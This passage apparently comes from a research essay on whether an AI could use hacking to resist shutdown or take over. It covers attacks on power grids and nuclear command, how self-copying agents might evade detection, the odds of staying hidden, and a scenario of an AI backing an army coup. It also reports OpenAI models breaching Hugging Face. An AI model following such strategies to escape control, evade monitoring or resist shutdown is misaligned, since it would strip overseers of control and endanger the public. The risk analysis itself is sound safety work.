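All these places could get help from somewhere that still had power. The US government spent about $3.9 billion on restoring Puerto Rico's electricity, or nearly $1,200 per resident, and clinics brought in dialysis equipment from the mainland. Ukraine imports electricity and spare parts from its neighbours. Tonga received water and other supplies from Australia and New Zealand.

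Puerto Rico had only about 1% of the US population, so there were roughly a hundred Americans outside the blackout for each person in it. If half the country had lost power, there would have been only one. Spending $1,200 on each person might still be affordable, but repair crews and large transformers would run out long before the money did. Countries that still had electricity might also keep their spare equipment in case they lost power next.

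No blackout has ever been worldwide, so the evidence doesn't show how well people would recover without outside help. It is most useful for predicting the effects of an attack on one region. Unlike a hurricane, an AI could in principle attack many countries at once.

### A runaway military cyber agent

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe partly because of this lack of geographical limits. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they write that the AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent.

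They expect states to build agents for attacking electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services puts pressure on an enemy. A small country might even want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government, as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. States in a hurry might deploy such agents before testing them properly. An agent could then escape its owner's control and, unlike a runaway drone, it wouldn't run out of fuel or ammunition. It could copy itself around the world and replace any copies that defenders removed.

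To the objection that such an agent would be too fragile to work without human supervision, Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks follow clear rules, so an AI can handle them more easily than a battlefield, and that the worms of 2017 caused enormous damage without any intelligence. Recent tests support this reply. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar thought AI was weakest at choosing and carrying out the final attack, but models have since completed attacks on simulated networks that the models had to plan for themselves.

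Another objection is that defenders would notice such a large program copying itself. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes of data that went unnoticed at the time, and suggest that the agent could put full copies only on machines with suitable chips. This makes survival plausible, though they concede that an agent split across distant computers would be slower and easier to notice, which they regard as an engineering problem.

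The weakest part of the argument is the step from an AI agent surviving to causing a catastrophe. An agent hidden in thousands of networks would still have to do damage faster than people could repair it. Missile attacks have done something like this to Ukraine, causing severe hardship. The agent could do worse by attacking Ukraine and the countries helping it at the same time, but it would need working attacks against many different grids.

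An AI agent could also cause what Dubber and Lazar call a catastrophe by doing far less than disempowering humanity. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end of what counts as catastrophic. At Puerto Rico's death rate, a similar disaster would have to affect about 250 million people to kill that many. This comparison is rough, since the hurricane killed some people directly and outside help saved others. Still, a blackout of several months across a continent could plausibly reach that threshold. Even then, people might still be able to find the agent and shut off the machines it ran on.

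Dubber and Lazar want water and power companies to keep manual controls, and governments to keep paper records, manual signalling systems and recovery plans that don't rely on computers. The evidence supports these measures, especially for restarting a grid. Modernisation can also weaken a backup. Stations in Germany's planned digital radio network for emergency services had two hours of battery power, while the older analogue ones had four to eight.

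But equipment that hackers can't reach may still need electricity. An electric pump with a manual switch won't move water in a blackout, and Puerto Rico's generators were of little use without diesel. Non-digital backups would be most valuable with stored fuel and staff who had practised using them.

### How long and how wide an outage would have to be

A regional blackout of a few days is enough to cause serious hardship. The first deaths may come within a day in very cold weather or among people who depend on medical equipment.

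Order would probably collapse only after weeks without power across most of a large country, with deliveries of food, water and fuel failing too. Going by the German timeline, the collapse could begin after about a week. Judging by Puerto Rico, people can hold out for months if help keeps arriving, so the size of the affected area matters at least as much as the length of the blackout. These are rough judgements, because no rich country has had a nationwide blackout lasting several weeks.

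An outage would have to be far more severe than any on record to stop societies from acting collectively. It would have to be close to worldwide, because any capable country that still had electricity could help the others or attack the AI's data centres. It would have to disable radio and satellites as well as the internet, and it might have to last for months or years while the AI made itself safe from attack.

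Such an outage would also threaten the AI. Data centres have backup generators, but these usually have enough fuel for only a few days, after which the AI would have to compete with hospitals for diesel. It could try to spare the grids that powered its own computers, but then people living nearby would have electricity too. A protected power supply, with machines or human allies to maintain it, would solve this problem, but hacking alone wouldn't provide these.

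Nobody knows whether engineers could carry out a black start while an intruder kept interfering with their controls, or how long they would keep coming to work if their families had no food. Armed forces may last longer than civilian services because they have their own fuel, radios and supplies, and train to operate when other systems fail.

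## Military networks and nuclear command as barriers

In the shutdown case, the AI has to stop soldiers as well as engineers. Troops can force their way into a data centre, and an air force can bomb it. Armed forces are probably the hardest of its opponents to disable by hacking, because they keep their most important networks apart from the internet, their equipment varies by country and age, and units can carry out orders they already have without a network.

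Modern armies depend heavily on computers. William Lynn, then the American deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that information technology "enables almost everything the U.S. military does" (Daniel, 2010, *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*). An American division without its computers might well lose to an enemy that still had its own. But an AI with no troops would have to do more than make an army much worse at fighting, because a few dozen soldiers with explosives and a written list of addresses could still destroy many of the AI's computers while the rest of their army was in chaos.

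The variety of military systems makes it harder to hack them all. In 2010, the American armed forces alone had 15,000 networks and 7 million computing devices in dozens of countries. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that attacking many different military platforms at once would take a separate exploit and means of access for each. The exceptions are parts shared by many weapons, such as computer chips and satellite navigation. Tampering with chips before they go into weapons could affect a whole arsenal, but Schneider thinks it would take many years of planning.

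Many weapons are easier to hack than one might expect once an attacker reaches them. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (Lin, 2021) cites American government auditors who reviewed security tests of weapons under development. Testers with "relatively simple tools and techniques" had taken control of systems and mostly gone unnoticed. The auditors thought the tests had found only a fraction of the flaws. So much of the protection seems to come from keeping attackers away from the systems.

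### What an air gap does and doesn't stop

In 2008, someone at an American base in the Middle East plugged an infected memory stick into a military laptop. The worm on it, Agent.btz, spread through unclassified and classified networks. According to the website of CHDS, an American centre for homeland security studies, Lynn said the Pentagon had not thought until then that anyone could get into its classified networks.

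Shachtman (2010) reports in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that a security company had put in its lowest risk category. The Pentagon still took nearly 14 months to remove it, and banned memory sticks for over a year. When the general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network, he couldn't get an answer for more than a month.

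However, the worm did no known damage, and it is unclear whether it sent any secrets to anyone. The classified networks had only very limited connections to the internet, so the worm's makers would have struggled to send it instructions or even learn where it was. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some of the officers who cleaned up the infection said its origin was never clear, and Shachtman wondered why a spy agency would use something so feeble.

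An air gap, or something close to one, therefore doesn't reliably keep malicious software out. It mostly prevents the attacker from communicating with that software afterwards. On an ordinary network, a hacker can explore, try something, see what happens and adjust. Software behind an air gap has to work from instructions its makers wrote in advance, as Stuxnet did after years of preparation for a single site.

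This would take away much of an AI's advantage. The models that beat AISI's Zero Energy network relied on testing their ideas as they went. An AI could try to get a full copy of itself across the gap, since a few hundred gigabytes will fit on a portable drive, but the copy would need suitable chips on the other side, which most military equipment lacks.

Air gaps may protect military networks less as armed forces adopt AI. Schneider describes armed forces using AI to sort through the data from their sensors. If an army installed a powerful model on an isolated network and the model turned against its operators, it would already have access that an outside attacker might never get.

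Air gaps can also be less complete than their owners believe. Lin writes that security specialists often find connections between networks that an organisation has described as separate. Air gaps can be temporary, too. Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, point out that a submarine may be cut off from other networks while submerged, but not during maintenance in dock.

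### How an order to use nuclear weapons works

*Nuclear command and control* means the people, procedures and communications by which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Most public information about it concerns the United States. The American system has four main stages, and each has more than one channel.

| Stage | What happens | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sensors detect a missile launch | Infrared satellites, ground radars |
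| Decision | The president consults advisers and chooses a response | Fixed, mobile and airborne command posts |
| Order | Commanders send a coded order, and crews check that it is genuine | Land lines, satellites, radio relays, long-wave radio for submarines |
| Weapon | Crews unlock and launch the weapons | Land-based missiles, submarines, bombers |

At least two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, are supposed to confirm a warning before leaders respond to it. A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and detecting and identifying the launch would take up much of that time. *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (Blair, 2017) estimates that the president would have three to six minutes to decide.

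Having several channels makes it hard to block an order, but does less to prevent a false one, because each extra channel is another that somebody might misuse. Codes, locks on the weapons and checks by the crews have to guard against false orders.

An attacker might want to disable nuclear weapons, blind or deceive leaders, or provoke a launch. These aims require very different levels of hacking ability.

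### Stopping the weapons from working

The best-known failure of American nuclear command was an accident. In 2010, a badly installed circuit card cut off launch crews in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour. The crews could not have fired the missiles or known whether someone else was trying to.

President Obama ordered a search for similar weaknesses. According to Blair, investigators found that the missile silos had internet connections through which hackers might have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. The flaw was serious and surprising, but it affected only land-based missiles, and the United States also had submarines and bombers.

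The closest thing to a successful attack of this kind is a reported American campaign against North Korea. Unal and Lewis cite reports that the United States got into parts of the country's missile programme and caused tests to fail. Debris from a rocket that North Korea launched in 2012 included parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea, so an attacker could have tampered with components before they arrived. North Korea still went on to build missiles that worked, even though it was one of the weakest nuclear powers and the attacker was one of the most capable states in the world.

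Disarming a nuclear state also leaves almost no room for error. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) point out in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that a single missile that gets through can kill millions of people. The attacker would need to reach nearly every weapon and be confident that the sabotage would work, without being able to test it on the real arsenal.

In the shutdown case, disabling every nuclear weapon would not be enough to protect the AI, because governments could usually destroy a data centre with conventional bombs. The AI would have to disable conventional weapons too.

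### Blinding or deceiving leaders

Disabling a government's warning centres looks easier than disabling its weapons, because there are fewer centres. Schneider thinks attacks on individual sensors would achieve little, since modern networks have many of them. The centres that combine the sensors' data are more tempting targets. An attacker might interfere with a centre's electricity or cooling, but most centres should have generators or other backups, so the disruption would probably be brief.

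Gartzke and Lindsay use CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme from the Cold War, to explain why brief disruption has limited value. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, the programme included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack, and to use computer-simulated voices to give false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have used these methods without also attacking the Soviet nuclear forces. Disruption alone would have achieved little, because "a blinded adversary would eventually see again" and would then expect an attack.

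An AI with no missiles would have the same problem, because it couldn't destroy the government's weapons while the government was blind.

Deceiving leaders takes more skill, because the false information has to be believable even when compared with the true information. Someone who wanted to fake a missile attack would have to make satellites and radars show the same attack, and might also have to fool the people who compare their readings. Schneider nevertheless considers false data the most dangerous kind of attack. A small manipulation might make operators distrust everything on their screens, even if nobody believed the false data.

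An AI could also deceive leaders without getting into a military network. Lin describes a crisis in which leaders under stress react to false or misleading material on social media. Current AI systems could easily produce such material. Intelligence services could still correct the leaders, so the material might influence a decision but would not reliably control it.

### Provoking a launch

The most direct way to provoke a launch would be to forge an order. According to Blair, the Pentagon discovered a flaw in the mid-1990s that might have let outsiders take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would confirm an unexpected launch order through a second source before acting on it. The new rule shows how people can limit the damage from a technical flaw, since it would also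 protect against other flaws in the transmitter.

An attacker could instead create a false warning. Gartzke and Lindsay list several accidental ones, including some from faulty computer parts and one from a training tape that somebody loaded into the live system by mistake. These accidents suggest that a capable attacker might be able to cause a false warning on purpose. But none of the accidental warnings led to a launch, because people checked and found the mistake.

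Getting caught may also be enough to provoke a launch. Spies and saboteurs break into systems in much the same way, so a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage. In a crisis, it may assume that an enemy is about to disarm it.

Gartzke and Lindsay work through what could happen when one nuclear state hacks another's command system during a confrontation:

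- If the victim doesn't notice, the attacker knows that the victim's weapons may not work, but the victim still trusts them. Neither side sees a reason to back down, so war becomes more likely.
- If the victim notices but can't repair the damage, it may give in. It may also decide to launch its weapons before it loses them.
- If the victim notices and repairs the damage, the military balance returns to what it was. But the victim has learned that its rival tried to disarm it, which may make the crisis worse.

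A victim might also detect an intrusion that never took place and react in the same ways.

An attempt to disable nuclear weapons can end in their use, and a partial success may be more dangerous than a complete failure. Disarming a nuclear state would take near-perfect hacking of many isolated systems, but a clumsy intrusion at a bad time might be enough to raise the risk of nuclear war.

Raising the risk of a launch is much easier than causing one on demand. The record of false alarms suggests that most attempts would fail, and an AI could not base a plan on something so unpredictable. It would also have little to gain, since a nuclear war would wreck much of the infrastructure it ran on. RAND researchers who studied extinction risk doubted that even such a war would kill everyone.

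Gartzke and Lindsay were writing about two states that know they are rivals. If the attacker were an AI, the victim might wrongly blame another country. This seems most likely before governments have discovered the AI. In the shutdown case, they would already suspect the AI, but a nervous government might still wonder whether a rival was using it as cover.

### When nuclear and ordinary forces share systems

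Armed forces increasingly use the same satellites, communications and command posts for nuclear and non-nuclear operations, which specialists call *entanglement*. For example, Lin notes that satellites that warn of a nuclear attack can also detect the shorter-range missiles used in non-nuclear wars. A country that attacked such a satellite to win a non-nuclear battle might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

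According to a 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), governments would probably have time to de-escalate after an attack on banks or hospitals. It said an attack that severely damaged ports or power grids would most likely come from a state already prepared for war. The report's greatest concern was attacks on military systems linked to nuclear command, because the victim might have only minutes to work out what was happening.

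HACCAs could make such accidents more likely by making operations cheaper and therefore more frequent, which would create more chances to hit the wrong system. The agents would also be harder to predict than ordinary malicious software, so a government might wrongly believe it knew what its own agent would do. States with good intelligence may know which of a rival's systems to avoid, but criminals and runaway agents may not know which these are or try to avoid them.

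The evidence from past cyberattacks is more reassuring. The studies Schneider reviews, which cover real incidents, war games and surveys, generally find that cyberattacks don't make crises more violent. For example, no country went to war over NotPetya. But no incident is known to have crippled a nuclear power's command system during a crisis, so past attacks are weak evidence about that case, which matters most here. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on war games, cautions that researchers can't yet say which routes from hacking to nuclear use are most likely.

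The chance that any single intrusion leads to nuclear war is probably very small, but nobody can give a reliable number. Thousands of careless intrusions into military systems would be riskier than the few careful ones states have carried out so far.

### Whether the barriers will last

Senior American officers have described the cyber threat to the present nuclear command system as "fairly minimal". Lin attributes this to the system being largely disconnected from everything else. Even its newer parts connect to old point-to-point wiring.

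The United States is now replacing much of this system. The new version will have more connections and far more software, and more software generally means more flaws. The F-35, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs, needs at least 8 million lines of code. The replacement can't wait indefinitely. In 2019, the general in charge of American nuclear forces said the old system might not be adequate in about ten years.

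More suppliers will also be involved, and each gives attackers a possible way in. Blair complained that the United States was already buying hardware and software for critical networks from ordinary commercial sources. According to Unal and Lewis, Russia long used only Russian-made computer hardware but had begun to import some.

New systems also lack a track record. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin observes that the old American system has not failed catastrophically since 1985, and engineers have had decades to fix the problems they found. He recommends running the old and new systems side by side for a long time and comparing their results. He also suggests a simple, independent backup that performs only the most essential functions.

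AI will probably weaken these barriers further. Unal (2018) wrote in *Cyber Armageddon* that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would need "extraordinary state-level capabilities". In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) thought most nuclear states had some ability to get into one another's command systems, but stressed that doing so remotely would be difficult. Both wrote before AI models could find unknown flaws in widely used software by themselves. An AI at the human-team limit could now do part of the work of such an attack with few resources, particularly where the military uses commercial products. It would still need a way into closed networks and accurate knowledge of equipment whose manuals are secret.

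Secrecy makes these barriers hard to judge. Outsiders can't test nuclear systems, and they know only the weaknesses that somebody chose to reveal. Blair learned about the transmitter in Maine by interviewing military officials. Worse flaws may still be secret, especially in countries that publish less than the United States. Even the governments that run these systems can't be sure how well they work. Nobody has tested the American one, for example, from end to end under real nuclear attack.

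But this uncertainty is a bigger problem for the attacker. A government needs only some of its weapons and communications to work. An attacker trying to disable all of them has to understand each one, and can't learn how they work by trial and error without revealing itself.

### What a decisive attack would have to cover

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They have different equipment, languages and rules about who can order a launch. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the weaker ones to be easier to hack, so an AI might be able to disarm North Korea but not the United States.

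Submerged submarines are particularly difficult to hack because they receive very little information from outside. An attacker who hadn't tampered with one in dock would have almost no way in. Cutting it off from its government wouldn't disarm it either. Every British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a backup command system called Perimeter for a similar purpose. A retired Russian colonel said that people still had to carry out the launch, but Unal and Lewis say it is unclear how automated the Russian system is today. An attacker who cut a nuclear-armed government off from its forces might therefore set off the response it was trying to prevent.

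Most of the other 180 or so countries have armies too. Few of these armies could bomb a data centre on another continent, so an AI could ignore the ones far from its computers. It could also spread copies of itself across many countries so that no single army could destroy them all, but then more armies would have some of its computers within reach. Many of these armies use old equipment with few digital parts. A unit with written orders, a map and enough fuel to reach the nearest data centre could cut the building's power cables by hand, without using anything an AI could hack.

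## How much failure and detection each job can tolerate

A thief loses little by failing to rob one exchange, but a single army that an AI overlooks can undo its attempt to disempower humanity. An AI could therefore be likely to succeed at theft and, with the same skill, likely to fail at disempowerment. The calculations below illustrate how large this difference can be, but most of their probabilities are invented, so they don't predict how likely either job is to succeed.

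### One success or all of them

Suppose a thief tries to rob 100 companies and has a 5% chance with each. The thief goes home with nothing only if all 100 attempts fail. Each attempt fails 95% of the time, so the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is 0.6%. The thief therefore has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If n is the number of tries and p is the chance of success on each:

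chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose an attacker has to disable 50 targets and has a 95% chance with each. The attacker wins only if every attempt works. If m is the number of targets:

chance of succeeding against all of them = pᵐ

An attacker with a 95% chance of success against each of 50 targets has about an 8% chance of succeeding against all of them (0.95^50). To have a 90% chance overall, the attacker would need a 99.8% chance against each target.

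| Chance of success on each target | At least one success in 100 | Success against all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 99.4% | Practically zero |
| 50% | Practically certain | Practically zero |
| 95% | Practically certain | 8% |
| 99% | Practically certain | 61% |
| 99.8% | Practically certain | 90% |

An attacker would also struggle to know whether its success rate had reached 99.8%. The two OpenAI models beat AISI's Zero Energy network in all 23 completed runs, but a model with a true success rate of 88% would win 23 in a row about one time in twenty. At 88%, an attack on 50 such networks would almost always fail somewhere. To be equally confident of a 99.8% success rate, an AI would need about 1,500 successes in a row, and it couldn't practise on the real targets without risking discovery.

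### Trying again without being noticed

The attacker's chances improve enormously if it can retry. Suppose it has only a 50% chance on each try but can make up to ten tries per target. It fails all ten about one time in a thousand. If k is the number of tries allowed per target:

chance of succeeding against all of them = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ᵐ

This gives about 95% for 50 targets, so a mediocre attacker with ten tries per target is far more dangerous than an excellent one with a single try.

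But this works only if the defenders don't notice the failures. Each target takes two tries on average, so the whole attack takes about 100 tries. If each try has a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, the chance that the attack stays undetected is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that it stays undetected and also succeeds against every target is about 35%. To have a 90% chance of staying undetected, the attacker would have to cut the risk on each try to about 0.1%.

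A try here means a whole operation, which can involve thousands of actions. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. For an attacker to have an even chance of staying hidden through that many actions, each action could carry at most about a 1 in 25,000 risk of detection.

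Hugging Face did catch the models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI to sort through its security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. By then, the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face later worked out that the intruder had been inside for about two and a half days. A thief might have been satisfied with that much time and access, despite being caught.

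Earlier models also struggled to stay hidden. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested AI attackers on simulated company networks and real web applications. When defences were active, the attackers set off honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to catch intruders, and left other warning signs. These tests came before GPT-6 Astra, but that model scored barely higher on evasion than its predecessor.

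### How long intruders stay unnoticed

The best regular evidence on detection comes from the security company Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for its clients. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises its investigations from 2025. The median *dwell time*, the time between a break-in and its discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Some intruders who used malware called BRICKSTORM, which hides on network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

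Organisations that detected an intruder themselves took about nine days to do so, while those that learned of one from outsiders took 25, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

A thief who needs only an afternoon can finish well within fourteen days. A decisive attacker has to keep all of its footholds until it is ready to use them, and the more it has, the more likely an early discovery becomes. Suppose that each of 50 footholds has a median dwell time of 122 days and the same risk of discovery every day. The median time until the first discovery is 122 ÷ 50, or about two and a half days, and the chance that all 50 survive a month is about one in 5,000. Even if each foothold had a median dwell time of 400 days, the median time until the first discovery would be only eight days.

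An AI could reduce this risk by breaking into all 50 targets at nearly the same time, which no human team has enough people to do. It would still have to do the slow preparation, such as learning how each site works, without leaving traces for defenders to find.

These figures probably exaggerate the attacker's difficulties. Mandiant can count only the break-ins that somebody discovered, so the best-hidden ones are missing. An intruder who survives the first few weeks may also be unusually hard to find, in which case the daily risk of detection would fall over time. On the other hand, a global attack would include military and government networks, which may be more closely monitored than those of Mandiant's typical client.

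AI may also shorten dwell times. In one test in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI defender detected an AI attacker in 32 minutes and contained it in 48. But AI defenders also made mistakes, and one lost the benefit of early detection after it failed to change the network's passwords and locked itself out.

### How reliably AI agents repeat a success

The formulas assume that tries are independent, like coin tosses. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same assumption to explain two common measures of AI agents. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. The first measure suits a thief, but a decisive attacker needs something closer to success on every try.

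Real agents tend to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday office work, the best agent solved 68% of tasks on a single run. If its runs had been independent, it would have solved about 97% of tasks at least once in three runs and 32% all three times. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84% at least once and 50% all three times.

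So there were more tasks that the agent always solved, and more that it never solved, than chance would produce. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found the same pattern in business software tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 58% of the time on one try, and its estimated rate of succeeding 20 times in a row on the same task was 47%. If the tries were independent, it would almost never do that. The older GPT-5.2 failed all 20 times on 77 of the 507 tasks.

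This clustering makes the calculation about retries too optimistic, because retries help only against targets that the attacker can sometimes beat. If 1% of targets are unbeatable, the chance of beating all 50 with ten tries each falls from 95% to 58%. If 5% are unbeatable, it falls to 7%.

Hacking tests include tasks that no current model can do. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges in a suite built on real software and hardware, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest group, called Elite. An AI that steals to gather resources can avoid targets that difficult.

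Failures can also do harm. The *CoworkerBench* agent solved 32 tasks on some runs but not others, and in half of those tasks it broke one of the task's rules on a failing run, such as by making an offer to an advertiser without approval. A hacking agent that fails this way might do something conspicuous.

A simultaneous attack also needs consistent timing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes agents that get the same result each time from agents that also take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing. An agent might breach every target but take an hour on one and two days on another, giving the slower target's defenders nearly two days' warning.

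### Shared software and spare targets

Targets can also fail together. Suppose the 50 targets fall into five groups of ten, and every target in a group uses the same software. If one exploit works on a whole group or on none of it, the attacker needs only five successes instead of 50. With a 95% chance of each success, the chance of compromising all 50 targets rises from 8% to 77%.

The same effect hurts the thief. If the 100 companies fall into ten groups of ten, the thief has only ten independent chances at 5% each, and its chance of at least one success drops from 99.4% to 40%. A sensible thief would therefore try several different methods.

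There is good evidence that shared software matters. A single faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of machines. Help Net Security reports that the three flaws Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025 were all in widely used business software, and that the makers didn't know about any of them when the attacks began. At least three more groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint after a fix was available.

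But a single patch can also protect ten targets at once. If each of the attacker's five exploits has a 10% chance of becoming useless before the attack, its overall chance of success falls from 77% to 46%.

The assumption that the attacker needs every target matters even more. If it needs only 45 of the 50, a 95% chance of success against each gives it a 96% chance overall. If it can miss only two, its overall chance is 54%. So anyone who argues that decisive hacking is nearly impossible because every attack has to succeed must show that a few failures would defeat the attacker.

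How many failures an attacker can tolerate depends on the targets. An attacker trying to black out a country can probably miss some substations, because hitting the others may be enough to bring down the grid. But if an air force is about to bomb the attacker's data centres, disabling a second radar station won't make up for failing to stop the air force. Suppose ten of the 50 targets are essential, and the attacker can miss up to four of the other 40. Its chance of success is then 57%, and nearly all of the risk of failure comes from the ten essential targets. In the shutdown case, the AI could reduce the number of essential targets by spreading its copies across many countries.

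### What discovery costs

A theft can pay even if the victim notices it in progress, as Binance did in October 2026. But a thieving AI has to keep the location of the computers it runs on secret. If each theft carried a 10% chance that investigators would find all of those computers, the AI would have a 59% chance of getting through five thefts, and it could stop whenever it had enough.

If people discover a decisive attack early, they can try to stop the rest of it by disconnecting networks, fixing the flaws the attacker was using, replacing stolen passwords, and warning everyone else. Suppose the attacker has beaten 25 of its 50 targets when somebody notices. With a 95% chance of beating each remaining target, it would have had a 28% chance of beating all 25. If the warning cuts its chance against each to 80%, the chance of beating them all falls to 0.4%.

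Defenders may not realise what they have found. Most early failures would look like the work of ordinary criminals or spies, who break into companies every day. If people recognise only one alert in ten as part of something larger, the 1% risk of exposure per try falls to 0.1%. In the earlier example with retries, the chance that the plan stays secret rises from 37% to 90%, and the chance that it also succeeds completely rises from 35% to 86%.

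When Hugging Face was broken into, the company knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its models' role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. By then, Hugging Face had closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and started replacing its credentials. If a victim misidentifies its attacker, the attacker's wider plan may be protected, but the attacker still loses access to that victim's systems.

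Discovery is less certain to unite people against the AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis, argues that an AI-driven attack on infrastructure might not provoke a strong response to AI itself. People may already be used to cyberattacks, blame a hostile country, or conclude that they need more AI for defence. These reactions are serious obstacles to a worldwide shutdown, but they matter less to an engineer, who can decide whether to disconnect a compromised power station without having an opinion about AI.

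Defenders also learn from thefts. Suppose the thief's chance of success starts at 5% and each attempt cuts the next one's chance by a twentieth. Over 100 tries, this reduces the expected number of successful thefts from five to one, and the chance of at least one from 99.4% to 63%, so the thief will probably still get something.

The same lessons could help defenders stop a later attack. If a wave of thefts led the 50 targets to improve their security so that the attacker's chance against each fell from 95% to 90%, its chance of succeeding against all 50 would fall from 8% to 0.5%. An AI that planned to do both jobs would therefore have a reason to steal with ordinary methods and save its best exploits for the later attack.

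### Which side gets only one try

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that humanity must get sufficiently powerful AI right on the first try. His essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares this to France's position before the German invasion of 1940. France could learn from having fought Germany before and from spending years building the fortifications of the Maginot Line, but when the German army came through a gap in its defences, France couldn't go back and extend the line. Similarly, people can experiment on weaker AIs, but if a superintelligent AI turns out to be hostile, everyone may be dead before they can use the lesson.

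In this argument, humanity must succeed on the first try. It's easy to confuse this with the claim that an AI's takeover attempt must work the first time, but both can be true. A commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that attackers and defenders in a war each get one try, and one of them often succeeds. Germany, for example, had only one chance to carry out its plan for getting round the Maginot Line.

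How much failure the AI and humanity can each tolerate depends on how strong the AI is. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith ties humanity's first critical try to the first point at which an AI could take over if it chose to. From then on, people depend on the AI not wanting to take over. Before that point, a takeover attempt would fail, and people might catch the AI and learn from what it did.

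An AI that has to beat 50 well-defended targets, with a 95% chance against each, hasn't reached that point. It gets only one surprise attack, which will probably fail. A much stronger AI with a 99.9% chance against each target would have a 95% chance of beating them all. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it, and that any visible failures would come from weaker systems.

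A weaker AI might prefer to wait until it was stronger, but *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that it might not be able to, because its developers could change its goals or replace it with a newer model first. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes a similar point and suggests that frequent retraining makes clumsy or partial attempts more likely than early writers on the subject assumed.

If several AIs make such attempts, the situation becomes harder for humanity, which has to survive all of them. Suppose ten AIs each try once, with an 8% chance of success, and people learn nothing in between. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 15%.

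Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn so well. They write that AIs have already tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that people have mostly been indifferent. When an AI misbehaves, they argue, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Hacking is a partial exception, because investigators can often trace how an intruder got in and close that route. They would find it much harder to work out why the AI attacked, or whether the next AI will attack too.

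## Hacking that only has to delay a human response

Suppose an AI has persuaded a group of army officers to stage a coup, and they need two days to seize the capital. Loyal units could stop them if they heard about it in time, so the AI breaks into those units' communications and fills them with contradictory reports for the full two days. By the time the units understand what is happening, the officers run the government and are protecting the AI's servers.

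*Delaying hacking* means breaking into systems only to slow or confuse a human response for a limited time. For example, an AI might cut off its opponents' communications for a few days. This gains it no resources and leaves their soldiers in place, so it helps only if something else becomes irreversible before people recover.

Russia's hack of Viasat's modems just before it invaded Ukraine is probably the closest real example of hacking to delay a human response. The hack disabled the modems on time, but the invasion still failed to take Kyiv.

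### How long the delay must last, and for whom

The difficulty depends mainly on how long the delay has to last and how many organisations it has to hold up. Suppose each organisation that could stop the AI has a 1% chance per day of seeing through the confusion and acting. If n is the number of organisations and d is the number of days:

chance that the delay holds = 0.99^(n × d)

| Organisations | Days | Chance that the delay holds |
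|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 10 | 61% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.7% |

Delaying ten times as many organisations lowers the AI's chance of success as much as delaying them for ten times as long. The 1% daily chance of an organisation working out the truth is invented, and probably too low. If it were 10%, the AI would have only a 21% chance of delaying five organisations for three days. The formula also treats the organisations as independent, but one that worked out the truth would probably warn the others.

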